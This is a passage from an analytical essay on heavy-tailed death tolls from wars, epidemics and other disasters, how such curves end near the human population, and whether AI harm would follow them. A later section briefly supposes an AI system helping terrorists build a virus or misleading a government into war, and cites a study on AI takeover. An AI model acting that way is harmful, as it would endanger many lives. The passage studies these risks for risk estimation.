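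Corral's main objection is to the shape of the curve. He found that a lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics well, from 1,000 deaths upward, while a power law was acceptable only above about 33,000 deaths, with an exponent of a = 0.34. When he compared the two directly, the power law was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths, but the lognormal was significantly better once he included smaller ones. The exponent also changed with the minimum death toll he used, rising to 0.45 for the 21 largest epidemics and passing 1 when he raised the minimum further.

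He then generated artificial lists of 72 epidemics from the lognormal. These showed the same drifting exponent and the two patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. On average, the 23 largest artificial epidemics appeared to follow a power law. The power law's good fit to the 21 largest real epidemics is therefore what we would expect from a lognormal.

The lognormal and power-law curves separate slowly as death tolls rise. Under Corral's lognormal, an epidemic that has killed 1 million people has about a 33% chance of growing another tenfold. That chance falls to 23% at 10 million deaths and 16% at 100 million. Under a power law with a = 0.45, it is 35% at every size. Corral warns against finding the lognormal reassuring. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, he calculated the average final toll of an epidemic that had already reached that size.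 Under the lognormal, the average was 109 million deaths, compared with 21 million for the 18 past epidemics of at least that size.

With his parameters, the lognormal's expected deaths per tenfold band of epidemic size would not peak until about 14 billion deaths, more people than are alive. So if either curve holds beyond the record, the largest possible epidemics account for most of the expected deaths. The dispute over the curve's shape therefore makes less difference than one might expect to which epidemics someone should worry about.

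Dividing each death toll by the world population at the time also makes little difference to the shape of the tail. When Corral repeated the fit this way, the exponent moved only from 0.34 to 0.35. It was 0.33 when he kept only the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, which leaves out the Black Death. These results suggest that no single event or choice of unit creates the heavy tail, although all three fits rely on records with the same gaps.

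A larger data set gives a similar exponent for a different quantity. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues gathered records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of which had a known duration and death toll. They stopped at 1945 and excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, to study how diseases behave without such measures. They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is the number of deaths per year per thousand people in the world. An epidemic that kills 1% of humanity in one year has ten times the intensity of one that kills 1% over ten years, though both have the same severity.

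Epidemic intensity followed a generalised Pareto distribution over almost four orders of magnitude, with a tail exponent of 0.71. The fit held when each observation was randomly changed by up to 50%. This supports the view that the rate at which epidemics kill is heavy-tailed, but total deaths need not have the same exponent, since they also depend on how long an epidemic lasts. A very wide lognormal might also look like a generalised Pareto over a range like this, so the result does not resolve Corral's objection.

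The frequency of extreme epidemics is harder to estimate than the shape of the curve. Marani and colleagues originally estimated that an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 would now occur about once in 400 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) raised that interval to about 880 years and the interval for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 from 59 years to 129, but didn't change the exponent.

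### A mechanism that leaves a gap

Corral also asks why epidemic sizes should have a power-law tail, and the simplest model of contagion gives an answer that matters for the idea of a natural line. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average and a fixed share of the infected die. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out and large death tolls are extremely unlikely. If R is above 1, the chain of infection may break early by luck, with few deaths, or it may grow until it runs out of people to infect. Outbreaks of every size occur only when R is exactly 1, and their severities then follow a power law with a = 0.5.

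For a single disease with R well above 1, the model predicts small outbreaks and enormous ones, with a gap in between. Corral suggests that this gap might fill because governments and frightened people act to reduce contagion as deaths mount, which may bring R down to about 1 and hold it there. The power law would then come from the human response to epidemics as much as from the diseases themselves. He calls this picture highly idealised, and it implies that a disease that spread too fast for anyone to respond could fall outside the power law. Variation between diseases would also make the gap less visible, because the historical record mixes many pathogens with different values of R and different death rates.

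### All causes together

Wars and epidemics also overlap with each other and with famine. Disease caused most of the deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas, and drought, famine and disease caused many of the deaths in China's nineteenth-century Taiping Rebellion. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives both examples and counts events by the share of humanity they killed, whatever the cause. He finds 85 that killed at least 0.1%, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Only 17 of them killed at least 1% within a decade, and 11 of those occurred since 1500, or about two per century.

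Steinhardt finds that among catastrophes that kill more than 1% of the population, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, a tail exponent of about 1. Catastrophes that kill at least 10% would then occur about once in 500 years. At that exponent, expected deaths would not be concentrated in the largest events the way they are for wars. But the exponent is estimated from only 11 events, which gives it a standard error of about 0.3, and the rate for catastrophes above 10% amounts to a single event since 1500.

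Below 1% there are fewer catastrophes than the same curve implies. Steinhardt counts 0.08 per year at the 0.1% level, where an exponent of 1 would give 0.2. Between 0.1% and 1%, the counts imply an exponent of only about 0.6. Historians may have failed to record many smaller disasters. Steinhardt suspects such a bias because the number of listed catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Alternatively, the curve may really steepen as severity rises, as a lognormal would. Either explanation could also account for the drift in Corral's exponents, and more accurate fitting can't tell them apart without better records.

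### Terrorism and other hazards

In published fits, death tolls from natural disasters have tails similar to those from wars. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, applied one method to several databases and found tail exponents of 0.54 to 0.64 for armed conflicts, 0.51 for earthquakes and 0.65 for storms. They suggest that similar mechanisms may lie behind all of them. Similar exponents are weak evidence for this, especially as they did not compare the power law with other distributions. Their exponent for wildfires, also 0.51, comes from 146 fires that killed 3,665 people in total. They fitted it above 50 deaths, so the fit covers less than a hundredfold range in deaths per fire.

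Terrorism is the clearest exception, with an exponent of about 1.4. The table sets it beside the others.

| Events | Severity measured as | Fitted above | Tail exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | Battle deaths | 7,061 | 0.53 |
| Wars of all kinds, 1816–2007 (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | Deaths | 3,000 | 0.63 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 (*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*) | Deaths | 200,000 | 0.62 |
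| The same epidemics (Corral) | Deaths | 33,000 | 0.34 |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 (Marani and colleagues) | Deaths per thousand people per year | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Catastrophes of all causes (*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*) | Share of humanity | 1% | About 1 |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman) | Deaths | 12 | 1.4 |

The contrast with war is less stable than it appears in the table. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite an earlier analysis by Clauset, Maxwell Young and Gleditsch of terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2005. It gave an exponent of 1.4 to 1.5 for the whole period, but the exponents for shorter spans within it ranged from 0.75 to 1.75. Some of those values are below 1, where the largest attacks would account for most of the expected deaths. The terrorism record also covers a much lower range of severity. The deadliest attack, on 11 September 2001, killed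 nearly 3,000 people, too few to place it among the 51 wars in Clauset's fit.

One plausible reason for the difference is that an attack usually ends within hours, whereas a war or an epidemic can keep growing for years. If that is right, the exponent for attacks depends on the weapons terrorists have used so far. An attack with a contagious disease would spread as an epidemic, so past bombings and shootings would be a poor guide to its severity.

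### How far the records reach

There is strong evidence that the severity of wars and epidemics has a heavy tail. The finding holds across different data sets, units and periods, and the lognormal, the main alternative to the power law, is also heavy-tailed. The evidence for an exact power law is weak, because nobody has shown that it fits the data for either hazard better than the lognormal does.

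Continuity, the other half of premise (1), is hard to check because the largest events in a heavy-tailed distribution lie far apart even when the distribution is continuous. With Clauset's exponent for wars, there is a 30% chance that the largest war in any record is more than ten times as deadly as the second largest. A gap between the largest recorded events is therefore no sign of a gap in the underlying distribution, and a real gap there could go unnoticed. The records can show continuity only where events are plentiful, which for wars means up to perhaps a million battle deaths.

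There is almost no data near the population ceiling, and no historical record describes an event that killed even half of humanity. The Black Death, the deadliest event on any of these lists, killed about 138 million people. That is one sixtieth of the number alive now, but it was about 35% of humanity at the time in the data that Corral used. Both the death toll and the population of the time are rough estimates. Steinhardt mentions a possible prehistoric fall of 97% in the human population, which may have followed the eruption of the Toba volcano, but he leaves it out of his counts.

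## The tail near the size of the human population

A power law has no upper limit, so Clauset's fit implies that about one in 1,600 wars above the minimum severity would kill more people than exist. Anyone who extends the curve that far has to decide where to reassign that probability. Assigning all of it to the death of everyone makes extinction distinct from every smaller disaster, while spreading it over less deadly wars leaves nothing in the distribution that separates extinction from them.

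The same problem arises with natural hazards. Their power laws typically hold only over a limited range, partly because the size of the system limits the largest events, according to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018). A wildfire, for example, can't grow larger than the forest it burns in.

### Hanson's two cut-offs

Hanson compares two ways in which the curve might end. He gives each disaster a strength S, which is the number of people it would kill if the power law had no limit. T is the population just before the disaster and D is the number of people who actually die. The hard cut-off is

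D = min(S, T)

(His printed formula has "max" instead of "min". This must be a slip, since "max" would make every minor accident kill everyone.)

Under this rule, every disaster with a strength above T kills exactly T people. The yearly chance of extinction is therefore the chance of a disaster stronger than T, which is k · T^(−a), where k depends on how often disasters happen. The survival curve follows the power law up to T deaths and then drops vertically to zero, so extinction has a point mass. With the exponent of 0.41 that Hanson uses for wars, about 240 disasters would kill everyone for each one that killed more than 99% of people but left some alive. He puts the chance of extinction under this model at roughly 1 in 1,000 per year, or almost 10% per century.

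The soft cut-off is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For small disasters, 1/T is negligible and D is almost equal to S, so the familiar power law holds. For very strong ones the number of survivors, L = T − D, is more informative. Rearranging the formula gives

L = T² / (S + T)

A disaster with a strength equal to the population now kills half of humanity instead of all of it. One ten times as strong kills 91%, and one a thousand times as strong still leaves about 8 million people alive. To leave fewer than s survivors, the strength has to exceed roughly T²/s, and the chance of that is

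P(L < s) ≈ k · (T²/s)^(−a) = k′ · s^a

where k′ = k · T^(−2a). The power law therefore reappears at the far end, this time in the number of survivors. With a = 0.41, each tenfold cut in the number of survivors multiplies the chance by about 0.39.

Hanson assumes that humanity needs 100 survivors living close together, because groups of about 70 people seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. His rough estimates are a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people, and a less than 1 in 3 million chance of one that leaves nobody. If survivors were scattered and isolated, many thousands might be necessary. If 10,000 were needed, the chance of a disaster leaving too few would rise to about 1 in 75,000 per year.

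### Why differences in resistance matter

Hanson explains the contrast by how much people differ in their ability to survive. Suppose each person has a resistance, meaning the strongest disaster they would survive. Everyone whose resistance is above S then survives a disaster of strength S.

Under the hard cut-off, the surviving share of the population is 1 − S/T, which reaches zero when S equals T. This would happen if people's resistance were spread evenly between zero and T. Nobody could survive a disaster stronger than T, so a disaster only slightly stronger than one that leaves a few survivors would leave none.

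Under the soft cut-off, the surviving share is 1/(1 + S/T). One person in 11 survives a disaster ten times as strong as T, and about one in a million survives a disaster a million times as strong. People's resistance to disaster therefore has a heavy tail, with an exponent of 1. With 8 billion people, the hundred most resistant could survive a disaster up to about 80 million times as strong as T, so extinction requires an even stronger one.

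Hanson thinks distance, stored wealth, health, intelligence and military strength might all produce such differences, and he cites biological studies in which the surviving fraction followed a power law. The amount of variation in resistance must also depend on the hazard. Living on a remote island helps against a contagious disease but not against an asteroid large enough to boil the oceans, so there is no reason to expect one cut-off to suit every type of disaster.

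If resistance varies little, Hanson sees prevention as the only hope and little point in preparing refuges for a last group of survivors, because a disaster would almost never leave humanity close to the borderline between survival and extinction. If resistance varies a lot, a refuge that saved a few dozen people might prevent extinction. In the soft model, halving the number of survivors that humanity needs reduces the risk of extinction as much as making such disasters about 25% less frequent.

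### The logarithmic transformation

The ceiling posed a technical problem for Cirillo and Taleb (2015) in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. Their data on 565 armed conflicts over 2,000 years seemed to have an infinite mean, which is impossible because a conflict cannot kill more people than exist. Even the deadliest conflict, China's Three Kingdoms wars, was far below that ceiling, killing 19% of humanity.

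To take account of the ceiling, they replaced each death toll x with a number z that has no maximum:

z = L − H · ln[(H − x)/(H − L)]

Here H is the world population and L is now the smallest death toll in the analysis. The transformation increases death tolls by more as they approach H. With H at 8 billion, the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 138.7 million, a toll of 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion, 7.9 billion becomes 35 billion, and a toll of all 8 billion becomes infinite.

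Cirillo and Taleb fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the transformed numbers and converted it back into deaths. The resulting average, which they call the shadow mean, includes disasters that the curve implies but have not happened. For wars, it was at least 1.5 times the recorded average. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, the shadow mean for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. They concluded that historical averages understate the danger.

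The transformation also assumes that the number of survivors, H − x, falls exponentially as z rises, since solving for H − x gives approximately H · e^(−z/H). Here z corresponds to strength in Hanson's models. Under the transformation, a strength of about 18 times the population leaves fewer than 100 people, whereas the soft cut-off requires a strength of 80 million times the population. The transformation is therefore much closer to the hard cut-off.

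Corral argues in *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) that nothing about epidemics justifies this choice. He shows that the resulting probability density rises without limit as deaths approach the whole population, in proportion to 1/(H − x). The distribution closely resembles a power law that stops at the ceiling, plus a point mass on the death of everyone. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, with the exponent of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated, the point mass has a weight of about 0.0014. This means that about one such epidemic in 700 would kill the entire human population, and Corral sees no reason to make that outcome so likely.

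Other formulas also keep severity within the ceiling, including one Corral suggests that has an adjustable parameter. When the parameter is 1, the formula is the same as Hanson's soft cut-off, and as the parameter shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches Cirillo and Taleb's transformation. To see how much the choice matters, Corral kept the exponent at 0.62 and the population at 8 billion, and calculated the mean severity of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths for different endings to the tail. The table shows some of the results.

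| How the tail ends | Mean deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|
| Exponential cut-off at 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Exponential cut-off at 8 billion deaths | 16.3 million |
| Power law that stops at 8 billion deaths | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Power law plus a point mass at 8 billion deaths | 29.9 million |
| Recorded epidemics | 14.0 million |

(Corral's 26.5 million differs from the original 20.1 million partly because he used a pure power law, while Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution.)

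The means run from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, and the point mass alone contributes about 11 million of the highest figure. The recorded average of 14 million is a poor guide to which ending for the curve is right, because the Black Death accounts for 5.5 million of it and one such event more or less would change it a great deal. Apart from those with an exponential cut-off, the curves are nearly the same up to about a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. He concludes that calculating a mean is pointless, because the result reflects the chosen model and not the data.

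### When extinction is a break

How the tail ends affects the chance of extinction far more than it affects the mean. The next table uses Clauset's fit for wars, with a = 0.53 and a new war every 1.91 years, and compares four ways the tail could end at a population of 8 billion. It treats battle deaths as all the deaths in a war. Each entry is the chance per year.

| How the power law ends | At least half of humanity dies | At least 99% dies | Fewer than 100 people survive |
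|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Logarithmic transformation | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Soft cut-off | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 66,000 | 1 in 89 million |
| Power law that stops at 8 billion | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 870 billion |

The bottom row spreads the leftover probability over all the smaller wars. All four endings fit the 95 recorded wars almost equally well, since the largest of those wars killed about 0.2% of 8 billion people. The four estimates of the chance of a war that kills half of humanity are within a factor of about three of each other, but the highest and lowest estimates for extinction differ by a factor of about 150 million.

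With the hard cut-off, almost every war that killed 99% of people would kill everyone, so extinction would be a true break in the distribution. With the soft cut-off, fewer than one in a thousand of those wars would leave under 100 survivors, and smaller numbers of survivors would be steadily less likely. With the logarithmic transformation, about half of those wars would end in extinction.

Premise (1) is that severities form a continuous distribution. We would expect a smooth record up to tens of millions of deaths whether or not there is a point mass at the ceiling, so the record can't establish that the distribution stays continuous up to extinction.

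### Extrapolations from wars and biological attacks

Several researchers have extended power laws to billions of deaths anyway. In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted one to wars. It gives each war a 1 in 200 chance of growing to at least twice the size of the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion battle deaths. If a new war begins every two years, the chance that one will reach 8 billion by the end of this century is about 1%. Clauset's fit gives almost the same chance per war, about 3.3 in 10,000. Anyone who reads either figure as the chance of extinction is assuming the hard cut-off.

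Clauset has made a less extreme calculation, for a war with a billion battle deaths. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, an interview with him, reports a median wait of 1,339 years, with a range from about 400 years at the 5th percentile to 11,000 at the 95th. He warns in the interview that nobody should use such figures as predictions. He made the calculation to test whether the statistics of recent wars could have held throughout history, and he thinks they could not, because history is long enough that a war of this size should probably have occurred. (For most of that time there were not a billion people to kill.)

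The exponent alone introduces a good deal of uncertainty. Its standard error in Clauset's fit is 0.07, and changing the exponent by that amount in each direction gives the following results.

| Tail exponent a | Wars above the minimum that reach the size of the Second World War | Median wait for a billion battle deaths | Chance per year of 8 billion battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1 in 36 | 580 years | 1 in 2,200 |
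| 0.53 | 1 in 61 | 1,300 years | 1 in 5,800 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 106 | 3,000 years | 1 in 15,000 |

At the size of the Second World War, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of three. At 8 billion deaths they differ by a factor of seven, because the error in the exponent compounds with every tenfold increase in deaths beyond the data. Moving the exponent two standard errors in each direction, the usual margin for a 95% range, would raise that factor of seven to about fifty.

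Even a fiftyfold range is small compared with the differences between the ways the tail could end. An analyst who reports only the uncertainty in the exponent will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about extinction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, apply a "naive power law extrapolation" to biological weapons. For terrorism, they take an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on chemical and biological attacks and assume one attack per year. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.000014. They assume that 10% of such attacks would eventually lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down afterwards, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year.

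For biological warfare, they use an exponent of 0.41 and a rate of one war every two years. They assume that biological weapons would be responsible for 10% of the wars with more than 5 billion deaths, and again that 10% of those would lead to extinction. The resulting extinction risk is about 5 in 10 million per year.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie present these figures as rough first guesses, and the calculations support that description. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they count between 1972 and 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five people. Extrapolating from five deaths to 5 billion spans nine orders of magnitude. The calculation for war starts the power law at a single death. Starting it at 1,000, the smallest toll in Clauset's list, would make the result 17 times as large.

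With the same exponent of 0.41 and a population of 8 billion, the hard cut-off would put the chance of extinction after 5 billion deaths at 82%, and the soft cut-off would put it at 0.07%. Neither figure includes people who die later because society has collapsed, so the assumed 10% is a reasonable compromise, but it is still a guess about the end of the curve, which the extrapolation was supposed to estimate.

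### Fits that make extinction astronomically unlikely

Vasco Grilo reaches a very different answer in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, which uses a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000. He measures the share of humanity killed in conflict each year, including civilians. A yearly measure has an advantage here, because a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not cause extinction if enough children were born in the meantime, but it would count as reaching the ceiling in an analysis of total deaths.

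Grilo first fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest 10% of years. Across these distributions, the median estimate of the yearly chance of extinction was zero, the mean was 0.6%, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. He points out that a 5% yearly risk would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving the six centuries in the data. The mean isn't much more believable, because it implies about a 3% chance of surviving that long.

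Because these results varied so much, Grilo relied more on a second method, fitting power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years. A fit to roughly the worst half of the years gave a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 2,900. A fit to the years in which conflict killed more than about 0.1% of humanity gave around 1 in 100,000, and a fit to only the 32 worst years gave 9 in a trillion. He argues that the most extreme years should count most in estimating the risk of extinction, and that 32 points are enough for a reliable fit.

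The curve in his data does steepen sharply above 0.1%, but there are several reasons to doubt that we can learn much about extinction from this. He attributes the steepening to the limit that population size puts on deaths, but the worst year in the data killed only about 1% of humanity. Cutting off a power law with an exponent of 0.53 at 100% would lower the curve by only 9% at a severity of 1%, and by 3% at 0.1%. Most of the steepening must therefore come from some other limit or from a feature of the data.

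One possible cause is the length of the worst war. The deadliest years in Grilo's adjusted data are from the first half of the seventeenth century, the time of the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 points may come from one war. A long war with a similar death rate each year puts a cluster of nearly equal values at the top of the list, and a curve drawn through them falls steeply. Successive years of one war are also not independent, so the 32 years contain much less information than 32 separate wars would.

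The ranking of the worst years also depends on an adjustment for missing records. Grilo assumed the catalogue captures 4% of deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900. These values came from Peter Brecke, who collected the data and described them as little better than a wild guess. Without the adjustment, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars. Grilo also fitted his power laws by drawing straight lines on logarithmic axes, the method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out to replace.

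A more general objection would apply even if the fits were perfect. Someone who doesn't know which model is right should average the models' probabilities of extinction, weighted by each model's plausibility. Suppose the hard cut-off has a 1% chance of being correct, and Grilo's estimate of 9 in a trillion is correct otherwise. The overall chance of extinction is then about 1 in 575,000 per year, nearly 200,000 times his figure. To bring the average close to 9 in a trillion, one would need to give the hard cut-off less than a 1 in 19 million chance of being right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly argue that uncertainty about a very small risk usually makes the risk larger, since it weakens the grounds for thinking the risk small.

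Grilo could fairly answer that a model deserves little weight if it conflicts with history, as the fits with a 5% yearly risk do. That objection counts against the most alarming of his 111 distributions, but not against the hard cut-off, under which humanity would have had about a 90% chance of surviving six centuries at the rate in the table. The average also depends almost entirely on the weight given to the most pessimistic model, which nobody has a principled way to choose. Still, averaging shows that an astronomically low estimate requires near certainty about how the tail ends. The historical data cannot provide that certainty, so it would have to come from knowledge of what stops wars and epidemics from growing.

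### What might limit the size of wars and epidemics

Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky, who found that the largest wars were rarer than a power law implies, suggested two political limits on a war's size. As a war draws in more of the population, public pressure to end it grows. The international system is also finite, with only so many states, alliances, weapons and fronts that governments can manage at once, so a very large war may become too complex to grow further. A third limit might apply as deaths approach the size of the human population, because a war that had killed 90% of humanity would probably have destroyed most of the soldiers, factories and food needed to continue it.

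These limits would make sense for a war fought over several years with conventional armies, but they seem much weaker against weapons that act quickly or spread on their own. Public pressure can hardly stop a nuclear exchange that is over in a day, and an engineered virus doesn't need a functioning government to keep spreading. Nineteenth-century armies probably lacked the means to kill most of humanity whatever their leaders wanted, so we can learn little from the wars of that period about a limit on wars with modern weapons.

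Grilo responds that weapons also improved greatly between 1400 and 2000, and that the tail of his data still looks thin. He puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 5.5 in 10 billion per year, roughly a ten-thousandth of the figure he attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. But his data include few years after the invention of nuclear weapons, and no war in which both sides used them. He accepts that evidence about particular weapons could justify a higher estimate than the historical record does, though he thinks that evidence would have to be extraordinary.

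Corral doubts that the world population is the right upper limit for epidemics. In statistical physics, the size of a system limits the events within it, but the largest events need not fill the system. His example is a simple branching model in which infection passes down a tree of contacts and each infected person infects one other on average, which is the critical point. The number of people in the tree grows exponentially with its depth, while the size of the largest outbreaks grows only with the square of the depth. If each person has two contacts further down, doubling the population adds one level, and the largest outbreaks hardly grow. Corral expects real epidemics to fall well short of the whole population too, although he lacks the data on where deaths occurred that he would need to measure the effect. The result also depends on contagion staying near the critical point, and a disease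 that spread much faster could reach most of the tree.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie list some biological reasons for a limit on how many people a disease could kill. To kill everyone, it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade every countermeasure, and there is often an evolutionary trade-off between deadliness and ease of transmission. As evidence against a limit, they cite Native American peoples that lost almost everyone after European diseases arrived, including the Western Abenaki, who lost 98% of their population. Disease has also driven some species extinct, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island.

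No known disease combines the worst traits, but each exists separately. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and the influenza of 1918 reached nearly every human community. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think natural evolution is unlikely to bring such traits together, but that biotechnology might. A limit that holds for natural epidemics may therefore not apply to engineered ones.

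A limit on fighting or infection might also not limit the number of deaths. In Hanson's example of a near-extinction disaster, only one in fifty survivors of the disaster itself lives through the social collapse that follows. A war could stop growing for any of the political reasons above and still leave billions of people without food, power or medicine.

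## Whether harm from AI would follow such a distribution

The curves for wars and epidemics are least certain near the population ceiling, but almost the whole curve for AI is uncertain because recorded AI incidents have killed few people. Premise (2), that harm from AI would follow the same kind of distribution, therefore depends less on records than on arguments about how AI might cause harm.

### The record so far

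The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each reported incident's severity from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the June 2026 version, which lists 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

A heavy tail would produce this pattern of many mild incidents and a few severe ones, but nobody can calculate a tail exponent from ratings. An exponent depends on how many times larger one event is than another, whereas a rating of 4 means only that an incident was worse than one rated 3. Giudici and colleagues therefore use the ratings only to rank incidents. They add that severity information in such databases is often noisy, because sources may apply scores inconsistently and annotators may disagree.

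The ten incidents rated 5, the highest score in the tracker, suggest that its scores are only loosely related to money. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published a similar scale on which a 5 for financial loss means at least $100 billion. That scale draws on the work of Simon Mylius, who also worked on the tracker. If a 5 in the tracker means anything similar, ten AI incidents have each cost that much, which is hard to believe. The raters were probably judging something other than money lost.

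Records of self-driving vehicles have a different weakness, in that they include too few severe incidents to show the shape of a tail. Of the incidents that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) covers, 96% are rated "negligible" or "minor" in severity, and only three reach "substantial". The paper recommends that future databases adopt the injury scales that road-safety researchers already use.

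Lawsuits at least measure harm in money. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that the largest loss from a single incident is growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which a court ordered the airline to honour. In 2025 Google faced a lawsuit alleging that false statements in its AI search feature had cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026 wrongful-death suits were also growing in number, and each might settle for millions or tens of millions. Copyright cases run into the billions, but they concern how companies trained their systems, not what the systems did.

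### Why nobody can fit a curve to it

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to fit distributions to deaths in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that goes back to 1982. At most a few dozen incidents involved AI systems killing people, and a reasonable count might be below ten. The table gives the chance that a severe incident would kill 8 billion people, according to two of the fitted curves.

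| Who counts as a victim | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed directly | 0 | 1 in 205 million |
| People killed directly or indirectly | 0 | 1 in 3 million |
| People killed or repressed | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 76,000 |

None of the curves passed a test of fit. The chance in the last column grows by a factor of about 2,700 from top to bottom, although only the definition of a victim changes. Freitas-Groff compares the exercise to forcing a square peg into a round hole and advises great scepticism about the results.

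Data on more incidents would reduce the statistical error, but the sample might not be representative. Journalists are more likely to report dramatic failures, so small incidents may be missing, as small epidemics are from historical lists, which would again make the tail look too heavy. Companies may also keep expensive failures quiet, which would make it look too light. Insurers can't easily correct for either bias. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) was in general policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues.

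The technology also changes faster than the record grows. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, a three-year record would combine agents whose longest tasks differ by a factor of about 500. Incidents may also be becoming less frequent relative to use but more severe. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of AI incidents doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Over the same period, the worst losses seem to have grown. A single curve fitted to all those years would therefore not describe either the old or the new systems.

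*Dark Speculation* divides possible AI catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An incident database covers only the first group. Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to learn from, so they estimated risk from the failure rates of individual components. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this approach fits AI poorly because it requires engineers to list the ways a system can fail, and general-purpose AI operates in settings too varied for such a list. They find no agreement on what should replace it.

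### Harm through wars, epidemics and computer networks

One reason to accept premise (2) without data is that AI could cause mass death by familiar means. An AI system might help terrorists make a virus, or start a war by misleading a government during a crisis. The virus would then spread from person to person, and the war would escalate as other wars have, so the death tolls would have the same tail as those of other epidemics and wars.

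Only a tiny share of AI incidents would have to take this route for those tails to dominate the deadliest incidents. Suppose the death tolls of 999 in every 1,000 fatal AI incidents follow a power law that starts at one death and has the exponent for terrorism, 1.4. The remaining incident starts a war whose death toll follows Clauset's curve. Only about 1 in 400,000 of the ordinary incidents would kill more than 10,000 people, compared with five in six of the wars. More than 99% of AI incidents above 10,000 deaths would therefore be wars.

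The combined curve would have a heavy tail, but it would not be smooth. Ordinary incidents become very rare well before 7,061 deaths, where the wars in the curve begin, so for every incident between 1,000 and 7,061 deaths there would be about 17 larger ones. Real wars can cause fewer deaths than that, which would fill much of the gap. Still, harm from AI could have a heavy tail drawn from several hazards without following a continuous distribution.

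The argument also assumes that AI would change how disasters start but not how they grow. That may not hold for an engineered virus that spreads too fast for anyone to respond. AI might equally make disasters smaller, for instance by speeding up vaccine design.

Cyberattacks are the hazard of this kind closest to AI, and researchers have now measured an exponent for them. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. They measured an incident's size by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the total number of claims in the data each year. Claims show only what an insurer has to pay, which can be much less than the full loss.

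The fitted density exponent is 1.74, which makes the tail exponent a = 0.74. An incident ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 times as rare. One of the paper's equations prints 1.74 in place of 0.74, but its result is right. Each tenfold size band adds about 1.8 times as many expected victims as the band below it, so the largest incidents contribute the most, as they do for wars. But a lognormal and a power law with a cut-off fitted the data about as well.

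Henderson and colleagues extend the curve to incidents 100 times as large as the breach of the MOVEit file-transfer software, the largest in their data. They expect one about every 206 years, costing up to $200 billion. The estimate is very rough, because the interval had a standard deviation of 621 years when they refitted the curve to 10,000 resamples of the data.

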